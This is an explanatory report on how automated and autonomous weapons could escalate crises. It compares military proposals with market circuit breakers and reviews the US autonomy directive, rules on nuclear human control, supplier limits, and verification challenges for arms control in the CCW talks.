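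Exchanges can also test a new rule before making it permanent. In August 2026 the SEC approved provisional price bands for overnight trading, expected to start on 6 December. The exchanges will collect data on how the bands perform and then propose a permanent version, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). Armed forces can run exercises, but they cannot observe thousands of real crises and adjust their thresholds afterwards.

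### A simple model of two sides reacting to each other

A simple model shows what a halt does and why one side's restraint is a poor substitute for one. Suppose each side responds only to the other's last move, A with *a* times its intensity and B with *b* times. After each side has responded once, the intensity is multiplied by *a* × *b*. The conflict grows if that product is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

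Suppose A's first shot has an intensity of 1, and *a* and *b* are both 1.5, so each response is 50% more intense than the move it answers. The product of *a* and *b* is 2.25, so intensity more than doubles every two moves. After ten responses, it is nearly 58 times that of the first shot. The table compares this spiral with a halt after the third move and with a case in which A shows restraint by setting *a* at 0.6.

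| Move | Both at 1.5 | Both at 1.5, halted after the third move | A at 0.6, B at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2. B | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 3. A | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.90 |
| 4. B | 3.38 | 0 | 1.35 |
| 5. A | 5.06 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 6. B | 7.59 | 0 | 1.22 |
| 7. A | 11.39 | 0 | 0.73 |

A market halt stops both sides at once, so neither has to stop first and be exposed while the other continues.

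A's restraint also ends the spiral, because 0.6 × 1.5 is 0.9, which is below 1. But it works slowly, as each side has to respond about seven times before the intensity halves, and A is outmatched throughout. If the exchange runs until it dies out, B's moves add up to 15 and A's to only 10, including its opening shot. A government would find this hard to defend to its public, even if it were the safest course.

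Restraint may also be too weak. When *b* is 1.5, the conflict fades only if *a* is below about 0.67. If B instead responds to each of A's moves with twice the force, an *a* of 0.6 gives a product of 1.2, and the conflict keeps growing even though A always does less than B.

Defense One describes a similar case on Amazon in 2011. One bookseller's software always set its price for a textbook on fly genetics at 1.27059 times a competitor's, while the competitor's software slightly undercut the first seller by always charging 0.9983 times its price. Multiplied together, the two factors come to about 1.27, so prices rose by about 27% each round, and the book reached $23.6 million. Starting from $100, it would take about 52 rounds to reach that price.

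The model does not include the time between responses. Ten responses at one a day give leaders more than a week to notice the pattern and change course, but at one a second they are over in about ten seconds, too soon for leaders to intervene. Faster weapons could therefore make a crisis more dangerous without making either side more aggressive, and a measure that only slowed the exchange could still be valuable.

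The model also leaves out most of what decides a real crisis. In it, each side only reacts to the other, so if A stops, B stops too. In a real crisis, B might want the strait and treat A's silence as an opportunity. Governments respond to what they think happened, and they may become more cautious or angrier as the danger grows. They run out of missiles, have allies who may join in, and can talk to each other. They also care about particular thresholds, such as the first use of nuclear weapons, which a single scale of intensity cannot represent. Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for any real pair of states. The model is useful for seeing how a spiral depends on both sides, but it can't predict a real one.

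### Halts can fail too

Market circuit breakers do not always work. China introduced one at the start of 2016. A 5% move in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the day. On 4 January the index fell 5% and triggered the first halt at about 1:12 p.m. After trading resumed, prices kept falling, and the market closed for the day at 1:33. Three days later it closed within about half an hour of opening, according to the timeline in Shine's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?*. The regulator suspended the rule that night.

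Critics blamed what economists call a magnet effect. Traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it starts, which pushes the price towards the threshold. China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six between the first two in the United States. The regulator said the rule had amplified volatility, according to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for research on emerging economies. But its spokesman denied that the circuit breaker was the main cause of the slump, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's Stock Cut-Off Trigger Gets Mixed Reviews As Market Plummets*. Since prices were falling anyway, we can't tell from two bad days how much of the damage the rule caused.

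American exchanges had already raised their thresholds for halting trading in 1998, partly because they feared that early halts might cause panic selling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading*.

A military circuit breaker could have its own magnet effect. Suppose A and B agree that all their automated weapons will stop once fighting reaches a certain level. A commander who sees that level approaching has a reason to fire the most important missiles before they stop, so the agreement would bring forward the attack it was meant to prevent.

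The American trouble on 24 August 2015 had a different cause. Prices fell sharply before the market opened, and safeguards on the New York Stock Exchange delayed the start of trading in many shares. Exchange-traded funds hold many shares but trade like a single one. Nearly half of the shares inside these funds had not started trading when the market opened, so traders could not easily tell what the funds were worth. Fund prices plunged, and the single-share rule triggered 1,278 halts that day, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products. These figures come from an SEC staff note described in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*.

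The delayed openings probably don't explain everything. A large fund that tracks the Nasdaq exchange was also very volatile, although all the Nasdaq shares had opened on time, and 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts. The law firm Katten, in its summary of the note, also points to the lack of a uniform approach among exchanges. Some market participants wanted fewer halts but could not agree on how to change the rules, according to InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*.

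That day, a halt in one place removed information that people needed elsewhere. In a military crisis, a pause that also shut down drones and radars would leave both governments without information when they most needed it. A pause that stopped only some kinds of weapon could also shift the fighting to others.

### What states have that markets lack

In some ways a military crisis should be easier to stop than a crash. A market has thousands of traders who don't know each other, while the crisis in the strait involves two governments, each with a chain of command. A's defence minister can order every ship in the area to hold fire. Nobody can give such an order to all the world's traders, which is one reason exchanges need automatic halts.

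War is also slower than trading. A trading program can send thousands of orders in a second at almost no cost, but a patrol vessel carries a limited number of missiles, and the next vessel may be hours away. Machines in an escalating exchange at sea could therefore run out of ammunition before the exchange became a war. People would then have more time to decide what to do next, though they might also have to account for the deaths of sailors.

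A one-sided pause works better at sea than in a market. In the 2010 flash crash, each firm that stopped trading removed a possible buyer and made the fall worse. A warship that stops firing may put its own side in more danger, but it makes the exchange less intense. Markets therefore need a coordinated halt more than navies do, although navies find one much harder to arrange.

Cyber conflict is the main exception to this. Scharre told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that he expected physical warfare to take decades to reach speeds beyond human control. Cyber operations already run at machine speed and need no fuel or ammunition. Defense One's essay imagines two countries, A and B, whose network defences automatically attack the source of any intrusion. A tries to steal information, B's software strikes back at A's networks, and A's software treats this as a new attack. If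 B's officers notice and switch off their software, B is exposed to whatever A's software does next. According to the essay, striking back in this way was not US policy at the time, so the example is a warning about a possible design.

Experience with automated weapons is only somewhat reassuring. Warships and air-defence units have had automatic modes since at least the 1980s, and Scharre knows of only a couple of accidents, including the Patriot incidents of 2003. But he notes that crews have rarely used these modes in combat. Most of these systems are also defensive. They shoot at incoming missiles and aircraft, so two of them facing each other would have little to react to. Opposing offensive systems could behave very differently, and there is almost no record of such encounters.

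### Who would trigger a military circuit breaker, and who would obey it?

Scharre sees the appeal of slowing warfare, but he told Rodriguez that he doesn't know how to do it. Brown, Gould and Hamilton offer the most detailed plan, an arms treaty that would require a circuit breaker in all military AI systems. The breaker would respond to an "escalation metric" based on factors such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons in use. If the metric rose too fast, autonomous weapons and decision-support systems on all sides would pause or scale back offensive action. Sensors and intelligence systems would keep running, to avoid the kind of information loss that hurt American funds in 2015.

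The paper acknowledges that combat has no central authority like the New York Stock Exchange, and suggests writing the rule into every system instead, so that each one stops by itself. But someone still has to calculate the metric. If each side uses its own sensors, A's systems may stop while B's continue, which puts A in the position of the restrained side in the model. If a neutral body does the calculation, both sides have to give it live data about their forces and trust it with a switch that could disable their weapons mid-battle and would be an obvious target for hackers.

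The metric could also fail in the cases that matter most. When A's vessel fires on B's sailors, the number of combatants, the area of fighting and the variety of weapons barely change, so the breaker probably wouldn't trigger. In an outright invasion, all three would rise sharply, and the breaker would stop the defender's AI systems when the defender needed them most. It would also stop the invader's AI systems but not its crewed tanks, so the pause would favour whichever side relied less on AI.

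Brown, Gould and Hamilton recognise that an aggressor might exploit the rule. They suggest designing the metric to catch subtler forms of aggression and allowing defenders a proportionate response. But if defenders may respond, both sides will claim to be defending, and the software would have to determine which side is, something governments themselves often disagree about. Brown, Gould and Hamilton also accept that defenders may suffer short-term defeats if that keeps a skirmish from becoming a war. A state that expected to be the defender might reasonably refuse such a rule.

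Getting governments to comply is an even bigger problem. An exchange can enforce a halt on traders because it controls the market, but a government controls its own weapons and could remove the circuit breaker from their software, perhaps overnight. The paper cites the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent, but its inspectors look for chemicals and factories, which are much harder to change than code. Each side would also have the strongest reason to cheat if it suspected the other of planning to.

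Defense One's essay describes a more modest "human circuit breaker", a person in the loop who can stop an operation before it runs out of control. An officer triggers the halt and the officer's own side obeys, which settles both questions. But this stops only one side, and it works only if the officer has time to act and judges correctly. In the strait, A's officer was watching the feed and the vessel still fired first.

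A and B could also each program their uncrewed vessels to cease fire and withdraw after a first burst, until a person ordered otherwise. They would not need a shared metric, because a vessel's own software can register that it has fired, and they would not have to obey an outside authority. Such limits reduce *a* or *b* but do not set both to zero, so they are much weaker than a market halt. A vessel that stops firing may also be sunk, but it has no crew, so A could accept its loss more readily than the loss of a ship full of sailors.

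## What can a state's rules for its own forces achieve?

Governments can make many rules for their own forces without a rival's agreement. State A, for example, could program its patrol vessels to cease fire after a first burst. The most detailed public example of such rules is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

The directive dates from 2012, and the Pentagon last revised it in January 2023. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered another update within 90 days, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). No new version appears to have become public by early December, about three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

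### What the American directive requires

The directive covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous weapons and of semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It excludes cyber tools, mines, unarmed vehicles and any system that is not a weapon. It therefore doesn't cover decision-support software such as Maven. Nor does it cover cyber agents, although cyber conflict already runs at machine speed. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive also doesn't apply to the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations.

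The directive requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase it does not define. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the situation, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. While the 2012 version was in force, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* tried to correct the common misunderstanding that a human in the loop was required. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision grew from 15 pages to 24 without adding any major new limits.

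The Pentagon normally requires three senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. The heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval, and the head of acquisition replaces the head of research for the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon is lawful, that it resists tampering and that its operators can understand it. Their list of checks does not include how a rival might interpret the weapon's behaviour. If the algorithms, targets or surroundings later change substantially, the weapon has to pass both reviews again.

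Testers must use realistic conditions, include an enemy who adapts, and look for unintended behaviour. After a software change, they must check that the critical safety features still work.

The directive's limits on time and area contain no numbers. A weapon must finish an engagement within the time, area and other bounds that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator before continuing. For example, a vessel sent to patrol a five-mile box for 12 hours should not chase a ship out of the box or keep shooting after the 12 hours are up. But its commander could equally have chosen a fifty-mile box and a month. The directive guards mainly against accidental escalation and does little about inadvertent escalation, since a rival may object to exactly what the commander ordered.

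Some weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, though they must still meet the testing and design rules. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, certain non-lethal ones, and operator-supervised defensive weapons that fire at equipment rather than people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need". Officials are most likely to claim such a need during a crisis, when a mistake would also do the most damage.

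### The patrol vessel under these rules

If A had copied the American directive word for word, its vessel might never have gone through senior review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels against "materiel targets", and a warship presumably counts as materiel even with sailors aboard. The equivalent exemption for crewed ships applies only to sudden or massed attacks, but this exemption has no such condition.

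The case depends on whether the vessel counted as supervised by the officer ashore. The directive calls a weapon operator-supervised only if its design lets operators stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". In the strait, the vessel fired before the officer could react. A strict official would have concluded that it did not qualify and sent it for full review, but a hurried one might have accepted its stop button as sufficient supervision.

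A could also write more specific rules. The table gives one version of each.

| Rule | What A could order | Effect on a crisis | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of engagement | Fire automatically at incoming missiles, but at ships only with an officer's approval | A misread manoeuvre no longer leads to a shot | A may lose the vessel to gunfire at close range |
| Limits on pre-delegated authority | Only the fleet commander may switch on automatic fire, and it lapses after six hours | The software has fewer hours in which it can start a fight | The vessel may be in manual mode when an attack comes |
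| Testing | Test against B's usual manoeuvres, jamming and false signals | Fewer faults reach the strait | Delay, and rare failures still get through |
| Logging | Store the sensor data, the software's reading of the scene and every command, and send a copy ashore | A's leaders learn sooner what happened | The records would expose the vessel's weaknesses if B obtained them |
| Procurement terms | Refuse delivery of any vessel without a working stop control and readable records | The other rules become technically possible | Higher prices and fewer bidders |

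The rule of engagement would help the most here, with little disadvantage to A. Suppose the vessel detects a threat 20 kilometres away and an officer needs 15 seconds to approve a shot. A missile flying at 250 metres per second takes 80 seconds to arrive, so the officer has time. One flying at 1,000 metres per second takes 20 seconds, which leaves only five seconds after approval. A ship at 30 knots needs about 22 minutes to cover the distance. Automatic fire therefore makes sense against fast missiles and is hard to justify against a ship, yet the directive's exemption treats both as materiel.

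Testing alone is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because wrongful shots should be rare and rare events are hard to measure. If a vessel gets through 1,000 realistic test encounters without a wrongful shot, that gives 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. If A has 20 vessels and each meets B's ships five times a day, there are 100 encounters a day, and the test results would be compatible with a wrongful shot roughly every three days. To be equally confident of no more than one a year on average, A would need about 110,000 clean tests. Even those would help only if B's captains behaved in a crisis as the tests assumed.

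Logging matters in the hours after the first shot, when A's own government is still looking for the cause, but it can't prevent that shot. The directive requires technology that the relevant staff can audit, but it doesn't explicitly require a weapon to record why it fired. A bill now before the US Senate would fill this gap. It would require systems to keep the data and logic behind each target selection, and it would create a central record of failures and near misses, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

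### Human control of nuclear weapons

A rule that only people may decide to launch nuclear weapons would exclude the kind of automatic system that Schwartz and Horowitz described to British MPs. American law comes close to such a rule. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a statement of policy and carries no penalty.

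The same Senate bill would go further and ban the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved it on 10 June 2026 as part of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. In July the House passed its own version, which Liang describes as less specific and more deferential to the Pentagon. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version that month in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight of the Department of Defense*. Congress had not passed a final bill by 17 November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain.

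In June, President Trump withdrew a rule that forbade agencies to remove the human from the loop in actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. The rule was in guidance issued under President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, and Trump's memorandum rescinded both. Its public text does not mention nuclear weapons, though a classified annex it ordered might. There is no public sign that the administration wants machines to launch anything, and the president alone can still order a nuclear strike. But because the rule was not a law, a new president could cancel it with a signature.

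Even the Senate's ban would cover only the decision to launch. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well, and AI could still help detect attacks. A president could therefore make the decision personally but still base it on a machine's false alarm. Banning automatic launch would prevent the worst outcome of such an alarm, a launch that no person considered, but not the alarm itself.

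### Rules in other countries

British policy also relies on broad wording. The Ministry of Defence asks for "appropriate human oversight" in its AI rulebook, and the policy behind the rulebook refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. Britain has promised since 2022 to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control, whatever AI it uses in them.

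Much less is public about China and Russia. China told UN weapons talks in 2021 that states should keep weapon systems under human control, and Russia gave delegates an outline of its armed forces' approach to AI in 2022. Neither has published anything like the American review steps, exemptions and waivers. Their forces may have strict internal rules, but outsiders can only guess at them from how the forces act. In February 2025, for example, Russia deployed the V2U, an attack drone that can reportedly find, choose and strike targets without an operator. Just Security attributes the description to Ukrainian intelligence, which has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as reckless.

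The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies to private companies as well as armed forces. National security remains the responsibility of the member states, so each makes its own military rules. If A were an EU member, the Act would cover the software that inspects cargo in its ports but not its patrol vessel.

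### How closely the Pentagon follows its own rules

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a rare outside review of American practice. It surveyed ten officials, each working on a different one of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field. Four said the requirements for their projects did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

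Ten officials are too few to describe the whole department, and some of their projects were at an early stage. The principles come from a memo and are not binding. But the directive on autonomous weapons requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the strategy that puts these principles into practice. In April, 29 of the 64 actions planned under that strategy were unfinished, according to UA.News' *GAO*. The office responsible had filled three of its ten posts and did not expect to fill the rest.

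The Pentagon is also trying to approve weapons faster. Its 2027 budget request would cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds, Liang reports, although the Senate bill would give that office more to do. In September, a memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. It also said commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo mostly targets duplicated reviews, so faster approval need not mean less care, and delay can endanger troops who lack defences against drones. An October letter on a new programme for autonomous weapons promised that the Pentagon would not declare them "ready on paper" and would judge them by competitions,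 exercises and combat, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reported. Combat tests weapons rigorously, but it may reveal a targeting fault only after a weapon has fired at the wrong ship.

### When a supplier sets the limits

Companies that sell AI to armed forces can write their own limits into their contracts. A dispute in 2026 tested how much power this gives them. On 9 January, Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance within the United States. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions", and the dispute went to court.

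The Pentagon had other suppliers. In May it signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to run AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. Trump's June memorandum then told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of these policies is that no company may be able, without the government's approval, to block, disable or substantially change an AI system that American forces depend on. Observers largely see the termination rule as a response to the Anthropic dispute, according to Nguyen and Horowitz's assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations.

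The dispute suggests that one supplier can withhold its own product but can't set policy while the government has alternatives. Setting policy would require several leading companies to refuse together, or one to sell something that nobody else could match. Suppliers have some short-term power. The memorandum allows exceptions of up to a year, including for "operational imperatives", presumably because agencies can't always replace a system quickly.

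The government has a reasonable argument against letting suppliers disable vessels remotely, because A's commanders could not rely on the vessels in their plans if a company could shut them down during a crisis. The argument doesn't apply to limits that the government and the supplier agree on before delivery, such as preventing a vessel from firing at ships without approval.

Anthropic's restrictions probably had little direct effect on escalation. They covered one company's models, and the Pentagon says its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Their indirect effect may have been larger, because the dispute brought the Pentagon's policy into public debate. Liang attributes the wave of Senate bills to growing unease about the administration's changes to military AI policy.

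### Does restraint lose to a faster rival?

The main objection to all these rules is that a state that makes its weapons wait will lose to one that doesn't. Pentagon planners made this argument in a targeting doctrine they approved in April 2026, which Bloomberg obtained. It warns that the speed of future war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The simple model of two sides reacting to each other gives the objection some support, since the restrained side was outmatched throughout.

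The objection is convincing only for some tasks. Against a fast missile, waiting for a person to decide can mean losing the ship, and the American directive already allows automatic defence in that case. The objection is also strong when communications are jammed, because a drone that has lost its radio link can't receive permission. But many decisions in a crisis are less urgent. A's officer had far more than 15 seconds to decide whether B's ship was attacking, and there was no benefit in the vessel making that decision sooner.

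Commanders also distrust weapons they can't control, whatever the rules require. The Altius, a drone made by the American arms company Anduril, can carry out a whole attack by itself, but an operator still has to approve each strike, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. Ukraine bans full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, even though it is fighting for its survival and faces heavy jamming. Trump's June memorandum, which aims to speed up military AI, still requires systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

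However, Just Security notes that such caution often comes from technical weaknesses, so it may fade as the technology improves. The evidence about the Altius comes from the man who sells it, so it may be biased. Even a commander who wants an obedient weapon may order it to do something that B regards as an attack. Self-interest should therefore produce decent safeguards against malfunctions, even in a fast-moving arms race, but it gives commanders much less reason to consider how the other side will see their orders.

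### What a rival can verify

A's rules can prevent a shot even if B has never heard of them, but they can reassure B only if B believes that A follows them. B has little evidence that A does. B can read in a published directive which questions A's officials must ask, but can't see from outside which mode a particular vessel is in at a given moment.

Even Americans can't check much about the rules for US forces. Human Rights Watch has called for transparent reviews of autonomous weapons and limited use of waivers. The new targeting doctrine is not classified, but the latest edition available to the public dates from 2018. Just Security reads the directive to mean that US forces are not currently authorised to deploy offensive, fully autonomous weapons. It found no reports that they have done so, but no official denial either. Chinese and Russian analysts are unlikely to trust a restriction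 that American lawyers have to infer.

Physical limits are easier to see than software. B can photograph a patrol vessel to check that it carries no missile launcher, and can track whether A's armed vessels stay out of part of the strait. If B's captains have come close to the vessels a hundred times and the vessels have always held fire, that is evidence of how A runs them on an ordinary day. It is weaker evidence of how A would run them in a crisis, when A might switch them to automatic.

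## What can treaties and international declarations achieve?

B has little reason to trust a promise about A's vessels if it cannot check whether A keeps it. A treaty could give both states the same rule and perhaps a way to check compliance, but no treaty yet deals specifically with military AI. In November 2026, after more than ten years of talks in Geneva, governments agreed to draw up an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. They did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

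### How an agreement could change a crisis

An agreement could remove a capability. If A and B had both kept a promise not to arm uncrewed vessels, A's vessel could not have fired on B's sailors. Removing a weapon can also make a surprise attack less tempting, which lowers *h* in Schelling's game. Both sides can then hold back even if a mistaken attack is somewhat more likely.

An agreement could also limit where states put their weapons. Suppose A and B each keep their armed vessels at least five nautical miles back from the middle of the strait, so that the two navies are always at least ten nautical miles apart. A ship at 30 knots needs 20 minutes to cross that gap, which gives officers time to ask what it is doing, but a missile flying at 1,000 metres per second needs less than 19 seconds.

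Finally, an agreement could make a breach easy to recognise. If A has only promised that a person will approve every shot, B can't tell from one shot whether A broke the promise or the software failed. But if A has promised to keep armed uncrewed vessels out of the strait, a photograph of one there with a missile launcher is enough to show a breach, and B can protest before anyone has died. However, a clear rule also puts pressure on B's government to respond to a breach it might otherwise have ignored.

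### Why past arms control succeeded or failed

Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the history of arms control depends on how much states want a limit and how easily they can make it work. States want a limit more if the weapon seems horrible, and less if it is useful in war. A weapon can seem horrible because it causes needless suffering, can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, or destabilises relations between states. A limit works better when it is clear, armed forces are unlikely to breach it by accident, rivals can check each other's compliance, and few countries have to agree.

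The ban on blinding lasers is one of the successes, and it has held so far. A 1995 protocol forbids laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. The rule covers a weapon's purpose and sets no limit on its power, so its drafters didn't have to predict how lasers would develop. Permanent blinding struck people as cruel, and no army depended on such weapons.

Germany and Britain entered the Second World War hoping to spare each other's cities, and for a while both bombed only military targets. According to Lamberth and Scharre, Hitler held back because he feared retaliation, and the law had little influence on him. But bombers were very useful in war, and because the rule allowed raids on military targets but not on cities, a crew could break it through a navigation error. After German bombs fell on London by mistake in August 1940, the restraint collapsed within weeks.

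Like the rule on bombing, a promise about how AI will behave can be broken by accident, in this case by a software fault. A ban on arming a vessel at all is less vulnerable to such faults, because they cannot put weapons on an unarmed vessel.

The laser ban is weak evidence that treaties change what states do, because armies gave up little. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control works most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. That is discouraging for limits on AI, which many armed forces expect to transform war. But the United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear missiles, which both valued highly. Those treaties needed only two parties, and they restricted what each side could build in peacetime, when no commander was under pressure to break them.

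Drafters also have to predict how a technology will develop. Before the First World War, states outlawed poison gas released from projectiles. Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915, which the wording technically allowed. In 1907 states banned the bombardment of "undefended" cities, but did not foresee how poorly air defences would protect defended ones. A treaty that defined autonomous weapons by the features of today's drones could become outdated in the same way.

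Whether a rule is legally binding seems to matter less than whether breaking it would bring retaliation. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that treaties often helped enemies coordinate restraint, but that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. The threat of retaliation therefore helps keep a rule in force, but once one side breaks the rule, retaliation helps destroy it. If a fault causes A's vessel to break an agreement, B may feel free to break it deliberately.

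### Why rivals struggle to verify AI

Nuclear inspectors can check compliance with a treaty by measuring physical things. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. Inspectors have no equivalent measurement for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, the kind of program behind most modern AI, but their methods do not yet give results that all experts would accept.

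B also can't see the program that controls when A's vessel fires, and A can change that program far faster than it could build a missile or a uranium enrichment plant.

**Inspection** of the vessel's code by B's experts or a neutral body is the most direct answer. But the code would also expose the vessel's weaknesses, so an inspection meant to calm B could make a surprise attack more attractive to B. Researchers hope to develop methods that confirm what a program does without revealing anything else about it. Even then, A could install different software after the inspectors leave.

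A monitoring device on each vessel could report every software change, but not necessarily the reason for it. If A has 20 vessels and updates each once a month, B would receive 240 alerts a year, nearly all for harmless changes. Lamberth and Scharre warn that an ordinary update on the eve of a conflict could look like a violation. The device would then have caused the kind of false alarm that is most dangerous in a crisis.

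A could instead build the restriction into a chip that nobody can reprogram. That would prevent A from quickly changing the software, but B would have to check that every vessel carries the approved chip and that no other computer on board can fire the weapon. A would also have to replace the hardware to correct a dangerous error in the locked code.

**Limits on physical features** apply to a weapon whatever software it runs. States worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones. Cold War treaties took this approach, banning whole classes of missile because a ban on only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to check. But states have to give up much more than the weapons they fear. Ukraine relies heavily on small armed drones and would be very unlikely to accept such a ban during the war. These limits are more realistic for weapons few navies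 depend on yet, such as uncrewed vessels with missile launchers.

States can also watch how a system behaves, for instance how close an uncrewed vessel comes to other ships, although a software update could change that behaviour overnight.

**Controls on computing hardware** cover the specialised chips that companies use to train large AI models. These chips are physical objects, and few companies can make the most advanced ones or the machines that produce them. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, including chips made in other countries with American equipment. These controls can work even if some chips get through, because training a leading model takes thousands of them.

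The controls become less effective over time. According to Lamberth and Scharre, the computing power needed to reach a given standard on one image recognition test halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that rate, it would fall to a sixteenth in three years. Running a finished model also takes far less computing power than training it, and others can steal or copy the model. Meta's language model LLaMA leaked onto a public message board in 2023, although Meta had tried to limit access.

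Chip controls also have little to do with most of the systems in the strait, because a program that recognises a ship and aims a gun does not need a giant model. And since the controls take years to slow a rival's research, they can affect a week-long crisis only by changing what the rival has built beforehand.

Better verification alone would not be enough. Inspectors know how to count nuclear missiles, yet New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

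### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. The members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. They adopted their most recent protocol in 2003.

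In 2023 the members told a group of government experts to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This wording let governments work on the same text whether or not they wanted a treaty. The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

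The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technology "operating together" that can identify, select and attack a target and cause death without intervention by a human operator. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari notes how broad this description is. It depends on what the system can do, so A's vessel would presumably count even on days when an officer approved every shot. An earlier draft required the parts to be "functionally integrated". Without that phrase, a distant sensor or analysis software might count as part of the weapon because it could feed information into an attack. Sari doubts that governments have settled what they meant.

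The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the other elements in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. International humanitarian law, which governs how parties fight in an armed conflict, applies to these weapons, and people must exercise control and judgement to uphold it. States should reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, and users should be able to understand the weapon's likely effects. Other elements deal with responsibility and accountability.

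The text became weaker before the experts adopted it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists changes that Russia, the United States and others insisted on. The final version no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, or their predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also covers only humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts covered all international law. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria also complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

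Several of the deleted words matter directly to escalation. A predictable vessel is less likely to fire by accident, and A could explain an accident more quickly if it could trace what the software did.

### Why governments could not agree to negotiate a treaty

On 29 October, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, for a resolution asking members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

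The vote overstates support for a treaty, because "an instrument" need not be binding. At the review conference in Geneva three weeks later, 98 states wanted binding rules, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. That is still a large number, but it does not include the United States or Russia, whose weapons matter most in a crisis between major powers.

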